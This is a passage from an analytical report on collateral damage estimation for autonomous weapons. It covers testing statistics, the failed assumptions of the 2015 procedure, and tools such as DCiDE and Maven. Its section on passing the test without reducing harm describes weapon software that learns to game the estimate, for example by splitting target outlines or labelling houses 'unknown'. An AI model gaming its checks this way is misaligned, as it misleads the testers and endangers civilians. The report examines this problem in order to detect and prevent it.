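The runs must also be independent. Twenty-nine people standing around one simulated explosion don't count as 29 runs, because a bomb that strays to one side endangers everyone there. Ten nearly identical attacks on each of 29 streets provide much less evidence than one attack on each of 290 streets.

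The tester also has to draw the runs at random from the conditions in which forces will use the weapon. A clean record in a simulated desert doesn't support any claim about how the weapon would perform in a city. If engineers change the software after a failure, they have a new system, so the count of runs starts again from zero.

### Why a directed search gives no rate

A directed search breaks the rule on random runs because it is designed to make failures more common than they would be in use. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, show how large the effect can be. They tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck in a simulation where another vehicle cuts in front of the truck. In each run, they added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position.

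| How the errors were chosen | Runs | Share ending in a collision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 2,000 | 0 percent |
| By adaptive stress testing, after training | 300 | 94.6 percent |
| By a second program, trained to find more varied failures | 300 | 3.1 percent |

The truck ran the same software in the random runs and the stress tests. The random runs show with 95 percent confidence that the collision rate in this scenario is below about 0.15 percent. Someone who mistook the stress-test result for a collision rate would get a figure more than 600 times as high.

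A directed search that finds nothing doesn't give a violation rate either. The search uses earlier runs to choose each new one, so 300 runs might all test similar scenarios. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that common search methods usually cover only a limited part of the possible failures.

Adaptive stress testing calculates a probability for each failing run it finds. This is the probability of one exact sequence of disturbances, which is tiny for almost any sequence. The chance of one particular series of 20 coin tosses is about one in a million, but the chance of getting at least 15 heads is about 2 percent, because many different series qualify. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, warn that people can mistake the probability of a single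 sequence for evidence of exceptionally low risk.

### Recovering a rate with importance sampling

Testers can get a rate from deliberately difficult runs if they correct for the difficulty. The method is importance sampling. As *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes it, the tester makes failures more likely on purpose, then weights each one to remove the bias:

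weight = probability of the run's conditions in real use ÷ their probability in the test

estimated failure rate = total weight of the failed runs ÷ number of runs

Suppose the drone's guidance fails in 1 flight in 1,000. The tester makes it fail in half of 200 simulated flights. In 40 of those 100 faulty flights, the drone explodes too close to a house, and none of the ordinary flights fails. The raw failure rate is 20 percent. But each failed run has a weight of 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002, so:

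estimated failure rate = (40 × 0.002) ÷ 200 = 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500

With ordinary random runs, the tester would need 2,500 on average to see one such failure.

An ordinary flight has a weight of about 2. If one had failed, it would have added a percentage point to the estimate, far more than the 40 faulty flights did together. Very large weights can make the estimate unreliable. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which applies the method to language models, limits the weights by mixing in ordinary runs. If a tenth of the runs are ordinary, no weight can exceed 10.

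The test also has to include every kind of condition that can cause a failure. Suppose radio delays cause one additional failure in every 500 flights, but the tester never simulates them. The estimate stays at 0.0004 when the true rate is 0.0024, six times as high. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) reports a similar error in a mathematical test problem with three separate failure regions, where one method missed the third region and its estimate was biased as a result.

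Lipkis and Agogino, who work at NASA, tried the method on a simulated aircraft landing in gusty wind, a problem simple enough to solve exactly. The true probability of failure was about 4 in 10 trillion. They estimated it from 10 million weighted runs, whereas ordinary sampling would need over a trillion runs to expect a single failure. Their estimate was 19 percent too low, which is impressively close for such a rare event. But a search program with too little training consistently underestimates the risk, they warn, and in a weapon test that is more dangerous than overestimating it.

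Long missions, such as a drone circling a city for an hour, are harder still. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) reports that earlier versions of importance sampling didn't scale to long sequences of decisions, and that its own version gave more accurate estimates on four test systems.

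The hardest number to obtain may be the probability in real use. For sensors, Warner and colleagues avoid measuring it by assuming the largest errors that a safety specification would allow, so a sensor that meets the specification should do no worse. Nobody can write such a specification for an enemy driver, so the tester can report how often the weapon fails when a driver heads for a school on purpose, but not how often drivers will do this.

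### Errors that the weapon and the simulator share

All of these rates describe the weapon in the simulator. If the weapon and the simulator use the same tables, the test can't expose errors in the tables.

Suppose the table gives a radius of 120 metres for a bomb, but on hard, flat ground the true distance is 150 metres. For a market 130 metres from the aimpoint, the weapon and the simulator both calculate a margin of +10 metres, when the true margin is −20 metres. The strike would pass every time, whether the tester repeated it 299 times or 299,000. The same thing happens if the weapon and the simulator both use a density table that puts two people in a house where ten live, or a map that labels a school as a barracks.

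Smaller errors matter too. Lipkis and Agogino note that leaving out a slight correlation between one moment and the next can make a real failure impossible to find. Warner and colleagues did not examine how well their simulated crashes would carry over to real roads.

To detect such errors, the tester needs a second model that predicts harm without using the weapon's own data:

| Part of the model | Likely shared source | Independent alternative |
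| --- | --- | --- |
| Weapon effects | Tables of effects radii | Simulated fragments, blast and debris, checked against damage at real strike sites |
| People | Average density for each type of place | Individuals who move about, based on local surveys and traffic counts |
| Buildings | The military's map and target database | Recent images and ground surveys, labelled by people who haven't seen that database |
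| Reliability | The assumption that the weapon works as designed | Malfunctions at measured rates |

The number of people in each building should vary from run to run. A house that averages four occupants may be empty one evening and hold 30 wedding guests the next, and a model that always puts four people there would never show the worst case.

Independence is hard to achieve. A tester who used the munitions group's simulations might repeat the group's mistakes, and two population models can share an error if both rely on the same old census. An independent model can also be wrong, but when it disagrees with the tables, the tester knows that at least one of them is wrong and which strike to investigate.

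### Passing the test without reducing harm

Engineers may train a weapon's software to satisfy the conditions, for example by rewarding it for destroying targets and penalising each violation. Blanchard and colleagues list poorly specified reward functions among the hazards of autonomous weapons. With such a reward function, the software could learn to pass the test without protecting anyone.

The 2015 procedure leaves several choices to the analyst. If the weapon makes its own estimate, its software makes those choices.

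| Choice | Effect on the result | Effect on civilians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outline two adjoining buildings as two targets instead of one | One estimate of 8 casualties becomes two of 4, each below a threshold of 5 | None, if the weapon strikes both |
| Record a flimsy house 45 metres away as "unknown" | The radius falls from 55 metres to 40, so the margin rises from −10 to +5 | None |
| Check only the nearest house, which is sturdy | The strike passes, although a weaker house behind it is inside the radius for its type | None |
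| Attack a market one minute after "day" officially ends | The estimate falls from 12 casualties to 0 | Almost none, if the traders are still packing up |

A planner who badly wants a strike approved has the same options, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff discourage the "unknown" label. But training may test thousands of combinations and reinforce whatever raises the score, without anyone deciding to cheat. The search program in the truck study did something similar. It needed to shift the other vehicle's apparent position to the left to cause a crash, but because of how its reward worked, it needlessly shifted that position to the right earlier in the run.

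If the drone improves the margin by learning to aim farther from the house, both the calculated risk and the real danger fall. The independent model can help distinguish this kind of improvement from one that only raises the pass rate. Suppose training raises the share of runs that pass from 80 to 99 percent, but the independent model still predicts an average of three injuries per strike. The software has then learned to pass the test without making strikes safer. Even a measure that tracked harm well before training may stop doing so once software has been trained to score well on it.

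Testers can reduce the problem by fixing target outlines, building types and times of day themselves, so that the weapon can't choose them. They can also search for runs in which the weapon satisfies every condition but the independent model predicts many injuries. This search would find loopholes the weapon exploits, as well as gaps in the procedure that it isn't exploiting, as in the case of the family on the road.

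### What a partial test still catches

These limits are a reason to be cautious about a pass, but they matter less when the test finds a violation. The drone at the warehouse attacked without identifying its target, and no correction to a radius or density table would make that acceptable. The conditions on identification, approval and fuzing don't use the tables, but the distance and casualty conditions do, so violations of those could be false alarms if the radius is too large.

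The truck study supports the case for partial tests. The second search program produced nine collisions. Four were unavoidable by the end because the truck could not brake hard enough to stop in time. The researchers attributed the other five to the planning software, and 2,000 random runs had found none of them. At the researchers' rate for computing time, each of the nine cost about 52 cents to find.

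The main danger is reading too much into a pass. If a weapon attacks no unidentified target in 299 random runs on simulated city streets, that is useful evidence that such attacks happen in fewer than 1 percent of runs on those streets. It doesn't mean that the weapon will harm civilians in fewer than 1 percent of its attacks, because the weapon could misidentify a target or injure people near the right one.

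Engineers can also save every scenario that produced a violation and rerun it whenever the software changes. The drone would have to pass the warehouse scenario each time, including versions in which the farmer drives out first.

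## Which assumptions fail when the weapon selects its own targets?

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2015 procedure rests on seven assumptions about how a strike comes about, some stated and others implied. All seven become weaker when a weapon selects its own targets. The most important is that someone has correctly identified the target, because no effects radius can protect people inside it. The radii, error rates and traffic figures below are invented.

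### The target is already identified

The Joint Chiefs call target identification the "first and most important step" of Level 1, and the analyst making the estimate takes that identification as given. An autonomous weapon identifies its target after launch, when the estimate may already have been made.

Suppose a drone mistakes a bus carrying 30 passengers for a troop carrier. The bus is on an empty road, 90 metres from the nearest house, and the drone's weapon has an effects radius of 40 metres. The distance margin is 90 − 40 = 50 metres, so the collateral damage call is low. The estimate is zero casualties, but the strike could kill or injure all 30 passengers.

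If 1 percent of the drones' attacks are on the wrong object, then over 1,000 engagements:

wrong targets = 1,000 × 0.01 = 10

chance of no wrong target = 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ = about 0.00004, or 1 in 23,000

If 10 of 1,000 targets were wrong and each held an average of four civilians, 40 people would be casualties. None of them would appear in an estimate, so all 1,000 collateral damage calls could still be low.

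The result is much worse if "1 percent" means the share of civilian vehicles that the drones misidentify. Suppose a search area contains 50 troop carriers and 5,000 civilian vehicles. Drones that recognised every carrier but misidentified 1 percent of the civilian vehicles would attack 50 of each, so half their attacks would be wrong. To keep wrong attacks to 1 percent of the total, they could misidentify only about 1 civilian vehicle in 10,000. Human planners usually avoid much of this problem because they start with a few targets, often suspected for reasons other than appearance, such as an intercepted message. A weapon that checks everything it sees against a description has to reject thousands of harmless objects.

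People also misidentify targets. CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, found that misidentification led to about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan. In one case, forces mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. CNA recommends comparing how often autonomous and other weapons hit the wrong people, and suggests that using autonomous weapons could count as a legal precaution if their rate is lower. An error rate of 1 percent might therefore be an improvement on human performance, but testers would have to measure the human rate in similar conditions to know.

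Better recognition doesn't help when an object's legal status depends on its use. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) gives the example of a civilian vehicle that is a lawful target only while an army is using it to take soldiers to the front. A weapon set to attack converted utility trucks could also attack similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. The ICRC therefore wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and military radars. Under that restriction, they couldn't attack supply trucks or a hotel full of troops.

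#### Counting the people inside

The rule for dual-use buildings suggests another repair. There, the analyst treats everyone in the affected part of the building as a civilian unless intelligence shows otherwise. The same rule for an autonomous weapon's targets would be:

casualty estimate = bystanders + people inside the target

The estimate for the bus rises from 0 to 30. With a casualty threshold of 5, the drone would have to hold its fire. But a real troop carrier with 20 soldiers would also exceed the threshold, while the drone could still attack a truck carrying two farmers. The rule would protect large groups of civilians but would also block attacks on some of the most valuable military targets.

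A less restrictive version multiplies the number of people inside by the probability that the identification is wrong. A troop carrier with 20 people and a 1 percent chance of error adds only 0.2 to the estimate. If the chance of error is 30 percent, it adds 6, and the drone has to hold its fire. This version fails if the weapon misidentifies a target but estimates a low chance of error. With an estimate of 1 percent, the 30 people on the bus would add only 0.3.

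A tester can simply count the 30 civilians on the bus from the simulator's record, whatever the drone's software calculated.

### The place is known

The procedure measures distances from a known outline or aimpoint. In *The Emergence of Armed Drones and Today’s Collateral Damage Problem*, US Army captain Henry argues that the military designed the method for stationary targets that people can reliably identify on satellite images, and that it can't deal adequately with targets that move or appear suddenly. The rule for moving targets helps, but planners using it still know which target they are after and roughly where it is going.

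A loitering weapon, which circles until it finds a target, has a search area instead. The nearest existing rule is the outline method, which analysts use when they don't yet know the aimpoints. Applied to a square four kilometres across, with a 40-metre effects radius, it gives:

hazard area for one known aimpoint = about 0.005 square kilometres

hazard area for the whole search = about 16.6 square kilometres

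The second area is more than 3,000 times as large. A single inhabited house anywhere in it makes the call high. That call is reasonable, since the drone might attack something next to the house, but it would rule out almost every search near people.

#### Keep-out zones

For moving targets, the Joint Chiefs already let planners measure the radius outward from collateral objects along the route. Planners could do the same for a whole search area and program the weapon never to attack inside those circles. They would already have some of the locations, because the 2015 text requires regional commands to maintain lists of protected sites, such as schools and hospitals, and encourages precise outlines of them. Planners would have to add any homes and other civilian buildings missing from those lists.

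Keep-out zones work best for small warheads. The table assumes 500 houses scattered at random across the square.

| Effects radius | Share of the search area closed to attack |
| --- | --- |
| 40 m | About 15 percent |
| 120 m | About 76 percent |
| 200 m | About 98 percent |

Real houses tend to stand in groups, so their circles overlap and rule out less ground. A weapon with the 200-metre radius would still have few places left to attack.

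The enemy could also exploit the zones by parking 30 metres from a farmhouse. In an ordinary strike, an analyst could take that case to Level 5 and the commander might accept a small casualty estimate, but a fixed zone removes that option.

The weapon also needs an accurate estimate of its own position. If false navigation signals shift that estimate by 300 metres, every keep-out zone shifts with it, and the drone could attack beside a school while its log shows it well outside the zone. A tester should therefore include navigation errors in the search and measure distances from the drone's true position.

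Recalculating the hazard area in flight, around each possible target, would avoid closing so much ground in advance. But the weapon would then have to find and classify nearby buildings itself, so its recognition errors could affect both its choice of target and the collateral damage estimate.

### The estimate is fresh

The Joint Chiefs call estimates "perishable", but the force commander can extend the age limit on images from 90 to 180 days if intelligence shows no sign of change in the area. An old image is less dangerous if someone looks at the target again just before the strike. With a loitering drone, hours may pass between a person's last look and the explosion.

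Imagine a drone searching a road between empty fields. At noon nobody is there. At four o'clock, families fleeing a nearby town stop in one of the fields for the night. If changes like this happen at random, on average once every 10 hours near a given target, the chance that an estimate has gone out of date after t hours is:

1 − e^(−t/10)

| Time since the last look | Chance of an important change |
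| --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 2 percent |
| 1 hour | 10 percent |
| 2 hours | 18 percent |
| 6 hours | 45 percent |

One fix is to give every estimate an expiry time. If commanders will accept a 5 percent chance of an important change, the estimate in this example expires after about 31 minutes. The drone must then stop attacking or receive a new estimate over a radio link, which the enemy can jam. Without a link, a drone that takes 40 minutes to reach its search area could never attack.

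The ICRC interprets the duty of precaution as requiring attackers to keep collecting information until launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. In its view, instructions issued in advance don't satisfy this duty by themselves.

The information behind an estimate needs an expiry time, as does the calculation. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) calls the strike on the school in Minab the deadliest reported in the war. The strike came about a decade after a wall had separated the school from the naval base. A weapon that recalculated its estimate every second from the old label would still have relied on information about ten years out of date. The trace should record the age of the oldest important input.

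### Someone will notice passers-by

The procedure leaves out unexpected passers-by, and the Joint Chiefs don't claim that someone will always be watching. But elsewhere in the instruction, they make attack controllers, weapon operators and others responsible for identifying civilian concerns near the target before an attack. In an ordinary strike, these people can spot some of the passers-by the estimate leaves out.

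Consider a road where one person walks past every five minutes on average. Crossing the 80-metre-wide hazard area takes a minute. If people arrive at random, someone will be inside it about 18 percent of the time:

average number of people inside = 1 minute ÷ 5 minutes = 0.2

chance of at least one = 1 − e^(−0.2) = 0.18

If an observer notices nine out of ten walkers and stops the attack each time, the chance that an attempted attack ends in a strike with a passer-by in the hazard area falls to about 2 percent. With a drone that looks only for vehicles, the chance stays at 18 percent. The collateral damage estimate is low in both cases.

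CNA compares autonomous weapons to early self-driving cars, which one study found were five times as likely to be in a crash as ordinary cars, even though they were never at fault. The cars followed the rules of the road but didn't anticipate other people's bad driving. A drone that omitted passers-by from its calculations, as the procedure allows, could have the same problem.

#### A last scan

The weapon could scan for people and moving vehicles before committing to an attack. The scan has to reach beyond the effects radius, because people keep moving until the explosion:

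scan distance = effects radius + speed × time from commitment to detonation

If detonation comes 4 seconds after the drone commits to the strike, the drone needs to check for people walking at 1.3 metres per second within 45 metres of the target, and for cars travelling at 15 metres per second within 100 metres.

Henry proposes using AI to look for passers-by and displaying the effects radius on a drone's live video so that the crew can see who is inside it. Either would help detect people in the open, but trees, darkness and roofs would still hide some people.

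The scan also makes the weapon easier to defeat. If the software can't tell soldiers from civilians, it has to hold fire for both, so a few soldiers could protect a truck by walking beside it. If the software tries to distinguish them, it will sometimes mistake a civilian for a soldier. Testers need to count unnecessary refusals to attack as well as attacks on civilians.

### The weapon works as designed

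The 2015 text assumes that "weapons will function as designed" and leaves out malfunctions and unknown delivery errors. A recognition error isn't clearly either of these.

Suppose the drone attacks the bus and lands two metres from its aimpoint. The engine, guidance and fuze all worked. The total error was small, because the drone had located the bus exactly and the delivery error was small. Enlarging the radius to allow for recognition errors wouldn't help the passengers, because they are at its centre.

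Recognition also depends on the surroundings. The ICRC says that users need to understand how the time of day, weather, and enemy deception might affect a weapon's sensors and software. An average error rate can hide these differences:

| Conditions | Attacks | Share on the wrong target | Wrong targets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear daylight | 800 | 0.2 percent | 1.6 |
| Dusk | 150 | 2 percent | 3.0 |
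| Smoke | 50 | 10 percent | 5.0 |
| All | 1,000 | About 1 percent | 9.6 |

Only 5 percent of the attacks take place in smoke, but they account for more than half of the expected wrong targets. If the drone never attacked in smoke, it would make 50 fewer attacks and cut the expected number of wrong targets from 9.6 to 4.6.

One fix is to state a recognition error for each set of conditions, alongside the total error in metres, and forbid attacks where the recognition error is too high. This takes many more tests, because every combination of sensor, target and weather needs its own figure. The drone also has to detect when smoke is obscuring its view. The enemy can also light fires to stop the attacks, or disguise vehicles in ways the testers never tried, so error rates from ordinary conditions may not apply in battle.

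The assumption means much less if the software continues to learn after launch, because the version that attacks the bus might differ from the one that people tested. Freezing the software before each mission would solve this, but it would also stop the weapon from adapting to a new disguise.

### Planners can judge each strike alone

The casualty threshold applies to each target separately. Suppose a swarm of 100 drones attacks 100 separate vehicles, with 0.3 expected casualties among the bystanders at each. The worksheet rounds each estimate up to 1, which is well below a threshold of 5, so all 100 calls are low. Together, the strikes should cause about 30 casualties:

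100 × 0.3 = 30

The procedure has no step at which anyone has to look at the figure of 30.

Risk can also build up for one person. Someone at the edge of a Level 3 radius may face a risk of a serious wound of almost 10 percent. If several strikes each put the same person at that distance, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one serious wound approaches:

| Strikes nearby | Chance of a serious wound |
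| --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 percent |
| 2 | 19 percent |
| 5 | 41 percent |
| 10 | 65 percent |

One strike can also invalidate the estimate for the next. Neighbours may run outside to help the wounded, or the first explosion may weaken a house that the second estimate treats as intact.

#### When every drone makes the same mistake

Suppose each of the 100 drones has a 1 percent chance of attacking the wrong target. If the drones make mistakes independently, the mistakes will be spread across many missions. But drones with the same software may all misidentify the same thing, such as an unfamiliar type of local bus. The table compares independent mistakes with an extreme case in which either all 100 drones are wrong or none is.

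| | Independent mistakes | One shared mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average wrong targets per mission | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a mission with none | 37 percent | 99 percent |
| Chance of 10 or more | Less than 1 in 10 million | 1 percent |
| Chance of 100 | Practically zero | 1 percent |

The swarm with the shared mistake looks safer most of the time. A tester could run 100 missions, with 10,000 attacks in all, and still have a 37 percent chance of seeing no mistake. The tester should therefore count missions, not drones, when using the results to support an error rate. Real swarms will usually fall between the two columns. Human crews can also share a mistake if they all receive the same bad intelligence, but their eyesight and training differ.

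#### A casualty budget and a staged release

Commanders could set one casualty limit for the whole mission. With a limit of 5 and 0.3 expected casualties per strike, the swarm could make 16 strikes, for a total of 4.8. The drones would need to share a running total. If the enemy might jam their radios, planners could divide the limit equally before launch, but each of the 100 drones would then get 0.05, too little for one strike. Launching only 16 drones would be simpler. The ICRC likewise recommends limiting the number of strikes in one operation.

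A budget limits the harm that the estimates predict, but it doesn't prevent 16 drones from attacking 16 buses. Releasing the swarm in stages would help. If 5 drones attack first and someone checks what they hit before the rest follow, a shared mistake leads to 5 wrong targets instead of 100. But the delay gives the enemy a warning, and the check only works if someone can see the results. Giving the drones different recognition software might also help, though programs trained on the same images may make the same mistakes.

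In the ICRC's view, commanders may assess the military advantage of related strikes in light of the whole attack, as when loitering weapons destroy the radars of one air-defence system. They must judge the advantage of each unrelated strike separately. A casualty limit for the whole mission would therefore be a policy limit added to the legal ones, and staying within it wouldn't make every strike lawful.

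If the drones in a swarm interact in complex ways, users may be able to predict the swarm's behaviour only as a set of probabilities. The ICRC argues that such swarms, if they use machine learning, would probably be indiscriminate by nature, in which case no budget could make them lawful.

### A trained analyst and an accountable approver stand behind the call

The 2015 standards require analysts to make accurate calls under supervision before making them in real operations. Analysts who go 12 months without making an estimate must recertify. The commander who approves the strike knows the target, the weapon and the analyst's call.

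For an autonomous mission, a commander may approve a description, such as "troop carriers in this square during the next two hours", rather than a specific target. If 12 strikes follow, the commander won't have seen a collateral damage estimate for any of them. The ICRC maintains that humans always make the decision to launch and remain accountable for it. But accountability doesn't give the commander the information that someone approving an ordinary strike would have.

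Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 said that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Suppose a swarm finds 100 targets in 10 minutes and one person must approve every strike. That person would have 6 seconds for each target. If a careful check takes 2 minutes, the unit would need 20 approvers to keep up. A single approver would need more than three hours.

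CNA argues for exercising more human judgment earlier in the process. From 2009, forces in Afghanistan paid more attention to civilian risks when planning operations, partly by learning what normal activity looked like in an area. CNA's analysis suggests that these and other measures reduced civilian casualties without apparent harm to the missions. People ran those operations, so the result is only indirect evidence about autonomous weapons, but it shows that decisions made well before an attack can protect civilians.

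Before an autonomous weapon is launched, a certified analyst could assess limits on the area, hours, target types, warhead, weather and number of strikes, and a named commander could approve them. The weapon would log every decision for later review, much as the Joint Chiefs want spoken field estimates documented. New software would need a fresh assessment, just as an analyst who is out of practice needs to recertify.

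The weapon would also have to treat a high call at Level 5 as a refusal, unless it could contact someone with authority to approve the strike. Without such contact, it could not attack a rocket launcher about to fire on a city if the launcher was next to a house with six people inside, even though the Secretary of Defense might have approved the strike.

The ICRC says users must make sure every strike the weapon could make will be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. If wide limits allow the search area to include a town, an analyst is unlikely to know enough to give users that assurance.

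### Fixed military objects in empty areas

Most of the assumptions hold for some autonomous weapons. Suppose a drone is looking for an air-defence radar on a bare plateau. The search area is again four kilometres across, but few people go there and the nearest building is 10 kilometres beyond its edge. The analyst draws a hazard area around the square, finds no collateral objects, and makes a low call that covers every place the drone might strike. Flat ground can make the true effects radius longer than the one in the table, but that hardly matters when the nearest building is so far away.

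| Assumption | Why it mostly holds | What could still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | The radar is military by nature and sends out a distinctive signal | A civilian radar has a similar signal |
| Place | The drone can't reach a building from anywhere in the search area | False navigation signals lead it out of the area |
| Freshness | The area rarely changes | Herders or displaced families set up camp |
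| Passers-by | With one walker a day, someone is near a given target about 0.07 percent of the time | Someone stops to rest beside the radar |
| Working as designed | The drone has few other objects to confuse with its target | The drone fails and crashes elsewhere |
| Single strikes | Expected casualties are close to zero, even for many strikes | All the drones follow the same false signal |
| Analyst and approver | They can assess the whole area before launch | Someone extends the search without a new estimate |

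This is close to how armed forces generally use autonomous weapons now. According to the ICRC, the usual targets are incoming missiles, military radars and warships. Armed forces mostly use the weapons where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out, and a human supervises almost all of the systems. Landmines, which the ICRC also counts as simple autonomous weapons, are an exception. The ICRC adds that militaries are developing weapons for a wider range of targets and situations.

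CNA also considers underwater warfare and air defence easier settings, because civilians are rare or easy to recognise there. The ICRC similarly says that submarines are hard to confuse with merchant ships because of their sound, shape and direction of travel. Friendly forces can still be at risk, and CNA's examples of attacks on them include a Patriot air-defence system shooting down a US Navy aircraft.

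The low call applies to radars only within the search area on the plateau. If a radar's crew tow it into a village, the original approval no longer permits the drone to attack it. A commander who wants to move the search area there needs a new estimate, and the outline method will give a high call because of the houses.

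## How far has the estimate been automated, and should a weapon compute it?

Software already does much of the calculation for human analysts, but people still supply the inputs, and there seems to be no public evidence that any US weapon makes the whole collateral damage estimate itself. A drone that could do so wouldn't have to wait for a new estimate whenever its target moved. There is a reasonable case for letting a weapon do the arithmetic, a weaker one for letting it count the people nearby, and the weakest for letting it decide how much civilian harm a target is worth.

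### The analysts' software

The main US tool is DCiDE, short for Digital Precision Strike Suite Collateral Damage Estimation. In a 2019 document that Defense Daily quotes, the Air Force said that "the joint community has mandated use" of DCiDE for "kinetic" weapons, which do physical damage.

DCiDE is part of a larger program, the Digital Imagery Exploitation Engine. DOT&E describes its main functions, which an analyst can use to:

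1. locate and describe the target;
2. predict how likely a given weapon is to destroy it;
3. measure its precise three-dimensional coordinates;
4. estimate the collateral damage and the risk distances for friendly troops;
5. produce graphics and send them to the right databases.

Because these functions are in one program, an analyst who switches to a smaller bomb can redo the estimate without retyping the coordinates into another program. In fiscal 2025, the munitions group's tools together had more than 18,000 accounts. The group was also developing a cloud-based version of the Digital Imagery Exploitation Engine.

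Some parts of the estimate are much easier to automate than others:

| Part of the estimate | What software can do | What the result still depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard area | Look up the radius and draw the circle | The right target and aimpoint |
| Collateral objects | Search a database for sites inside the circle | A complete and current database |
| Casualties | Multiply area, density and casualty factor | How many people are really there |
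| Approval | Compare the total with a limit | Who chose the limit, and for which target |

US Central Command told Defense Daily around January 2021 that the methodology was not "an algorithm or computer program", and that tools such as DCiDE needed direct input from trained analysts. The Pentagon had released nothing on whether DCiDE reduced civilian casualties. When Defense Daily asked Larry Lewis, who has studied civilian casualties for the military, he replied, "we don't really have an answer." The software probably prevents arithmetic errors, but it can't correct a wrong input.

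Just before the 2017 strike in Mosul, planners didn't make even an informal estimate, because the snipers were an immediate threat to Iraqi troops within 65 metres of the building. A faster tool might have let them make one. But although more than 100 people were inside, the planners' information indicated a low probability of civilians in the building, so the tool would probably have produced a low number.

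### What Maven does

Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, develops AI that finds objects in images and video. Palantir built the Maven Smart System, which puts these detections on a map with other intelligence. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that a user can select a detected object, compare the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, and order the strike. The software can rank the options by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike.

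Officials mostly praise Maven's speed. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Stanley (2026), told Congress in May, in *Written Statement for the Record*, that Maven and a companion data platform had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in the war with Iran. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that the strikes took 38 days and that the number of users grew from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September.

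Neither Stanley's statement nor CSIS's list of six basic capabilities mentions collateral damage estimation. The list isn't exhaustive, so Maven may well exchange data with DCiDE. The public doesn't know how many of the 13,000 targets had a full estimate, or how old the information behind those estimates was.

The campaign averaged about 342 targets a day. If each estimate took 20 minutes, a day's estimates would take 114 hours, so roughly 14 analysts working eight-hour shifts could have done the arithmetic. Checking whether the 342 places had changed since the last good image could take much longer.

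Palantir's publicly described software comes closest to automating the estimate with its "collateral concern check". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a 2025 demonstration of the software, which searches for schools, hospitals and other civilian sites within a radius of the target that commanders can set. It always uses the military's No-Strike List, and commanders can choose what other data it uses and how many checks to run. AI can also look for civilians in photos, videos and reports, and an operator confirms or rejects each finding.

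This covers the Level 1 search for collateral objects, not the casualty calculation, but it could still catch a serious mistake. The search circle includes the target itself, so such a search should have flagged the school in Minab, which was the target, if any of the databases had marked it as a school. It would have found nothing wrong if all the databases had repeated the old military label.

CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* proposes two other uses for AI. One program would watch the area around a target and alert the crew when more people appeared. Another would compare the images used for the estimate with newer ones and point out changes. Both would help with weaknesses in the procedure while leaving the decision to people.

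It is hard to tell how much of the estimate people still check. According to *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, Palantir representatives told Rozouvan that parts of the process can be automated to the point where a person approves the target and the system connects the sensor to the weapon. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes a March 2026 post by Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, saying that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot, but a person can make that decision without having checked the estimate behind it.

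Fewer specialists are available to do that checking. The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, while developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments (Turse, 2026, *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*).

### The Somalia study

The journalist Katrina Manson reported that Maven's object detection reached US forces in Somalia in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars and The Intercept, compares civilian harm in the two years before and the two years after that date. The table uses figures from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), and deaths per strike are calculated from them.

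| | Two years before | Two years after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, but much of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher death toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

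The change in the share of harmful strikes may be due to chance. The figures work out to about 9 harmful strikes before Maven and just over 30 after it. If the risk per strike had stayed the same, a change this large in the share would still occur roughly a quarter of the time.

Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and the administration loosened those rules. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased civilian deaths without Maven. Maven could also have contributed by finding more targets, which was one of its purposes.

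A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with others in the same region and months, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI and may not always know. Central Command said it had "no way of knowing" whether a February 2024 strike that killed an Iraqi student was among those its technology chief had described as AI-assisted, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026).

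Shabibi reasonably concludes that there is no evidence AI reduced harm in Somalia, but the figures are also weak evidence that AI increased it. They are even weaker evidence about automated casualty estimates, because Maven was used there to find and track targets, not to predict how many bystanders a strike would hurt.

### Counting people in Gaza

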